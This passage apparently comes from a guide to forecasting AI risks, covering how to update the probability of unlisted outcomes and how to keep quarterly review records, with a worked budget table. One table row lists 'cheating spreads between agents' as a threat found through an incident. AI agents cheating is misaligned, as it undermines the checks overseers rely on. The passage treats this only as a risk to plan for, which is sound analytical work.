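Discovering C is also evidence about the quality of the list. Suppose the forecaster's 20% was the average of two equally likely cases, a good list that omits 10% of the probability and a poor one that omits 30%. If a discovery like C is three times as likely with a poor list, the chance that the list is poor rises from 50% to 75%. The total probability of everything missing from the original list, including C, should then rise to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30%, or 25%. If C accounts for 8 percentage points of that, the remainder is 17%, not the 12% left by subtracting C from the original 20%. If C accounts for only 4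 points, the remainder rises to 21%, despite C's removal.

The size of the remainder should also depend on how the forecaster found C. If a thorough search turned up only C, the remainder can shrink. If such a search missed C and the forecaster later found it by accident, the search was weaker than it seemed, and the remainder should probably grow.

An unlisted outcome that happens is stronger evidence than one that someone has only thought of. If an unlisted developer wins the next open-weight contest, the invented record of three misses in ten lists becomes four in eleven, and the estimate for the following contest under the rule of succession rises from 33% to 38%.

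### Reviews and records

Forecasters should set review dates in advance, because otherwise they will tend to review the list only after a surprise. Every three months is reasonable for AI, with an extra review whenever a signpost appears or an incident fits no category. At each review, they should record what they added, how they found it and whether it changed a decision. The developer in the budget example, starting with a remainder of 8%, might have this record after nine months:

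| Review | Item added | How the company found it | Item's probability | Remainder | Everything missing from the first list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | – | 8% | 8% |
| April | Users stop taking medicine | A nurse on the review team | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| July | Cheating spreads between agents | An incident | 1% | 9% | 12% |
| October | None | A search that restored nine of ten deleted threats | – | 6% | 9% |

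The last column adds the new items to the current remainder. By October, the company's estimate for everything missing from the January list had risen slightly, from 8% to 9%. The remainder alone had fallen from 8% to 6%, so someone who looked only at that figure might mistakenly think that the company had started too high.

The column showing how the company found each item helps it judge its search. If most additions come from incidents, the reviewers are finding threats too late, and the company should change who searches or how. The company should also record when a revision doesn't change the plan. Here the remainder stays between 1.25% and 20% throughout, but the new items have raised the total probability of harm, so the company has to recalculate the split. With October's figures, the even split saves about $52 million, compared with $43 million for the general safeguard and $40 million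 for the cyber safeguard, so the company has no reason to change its budget.
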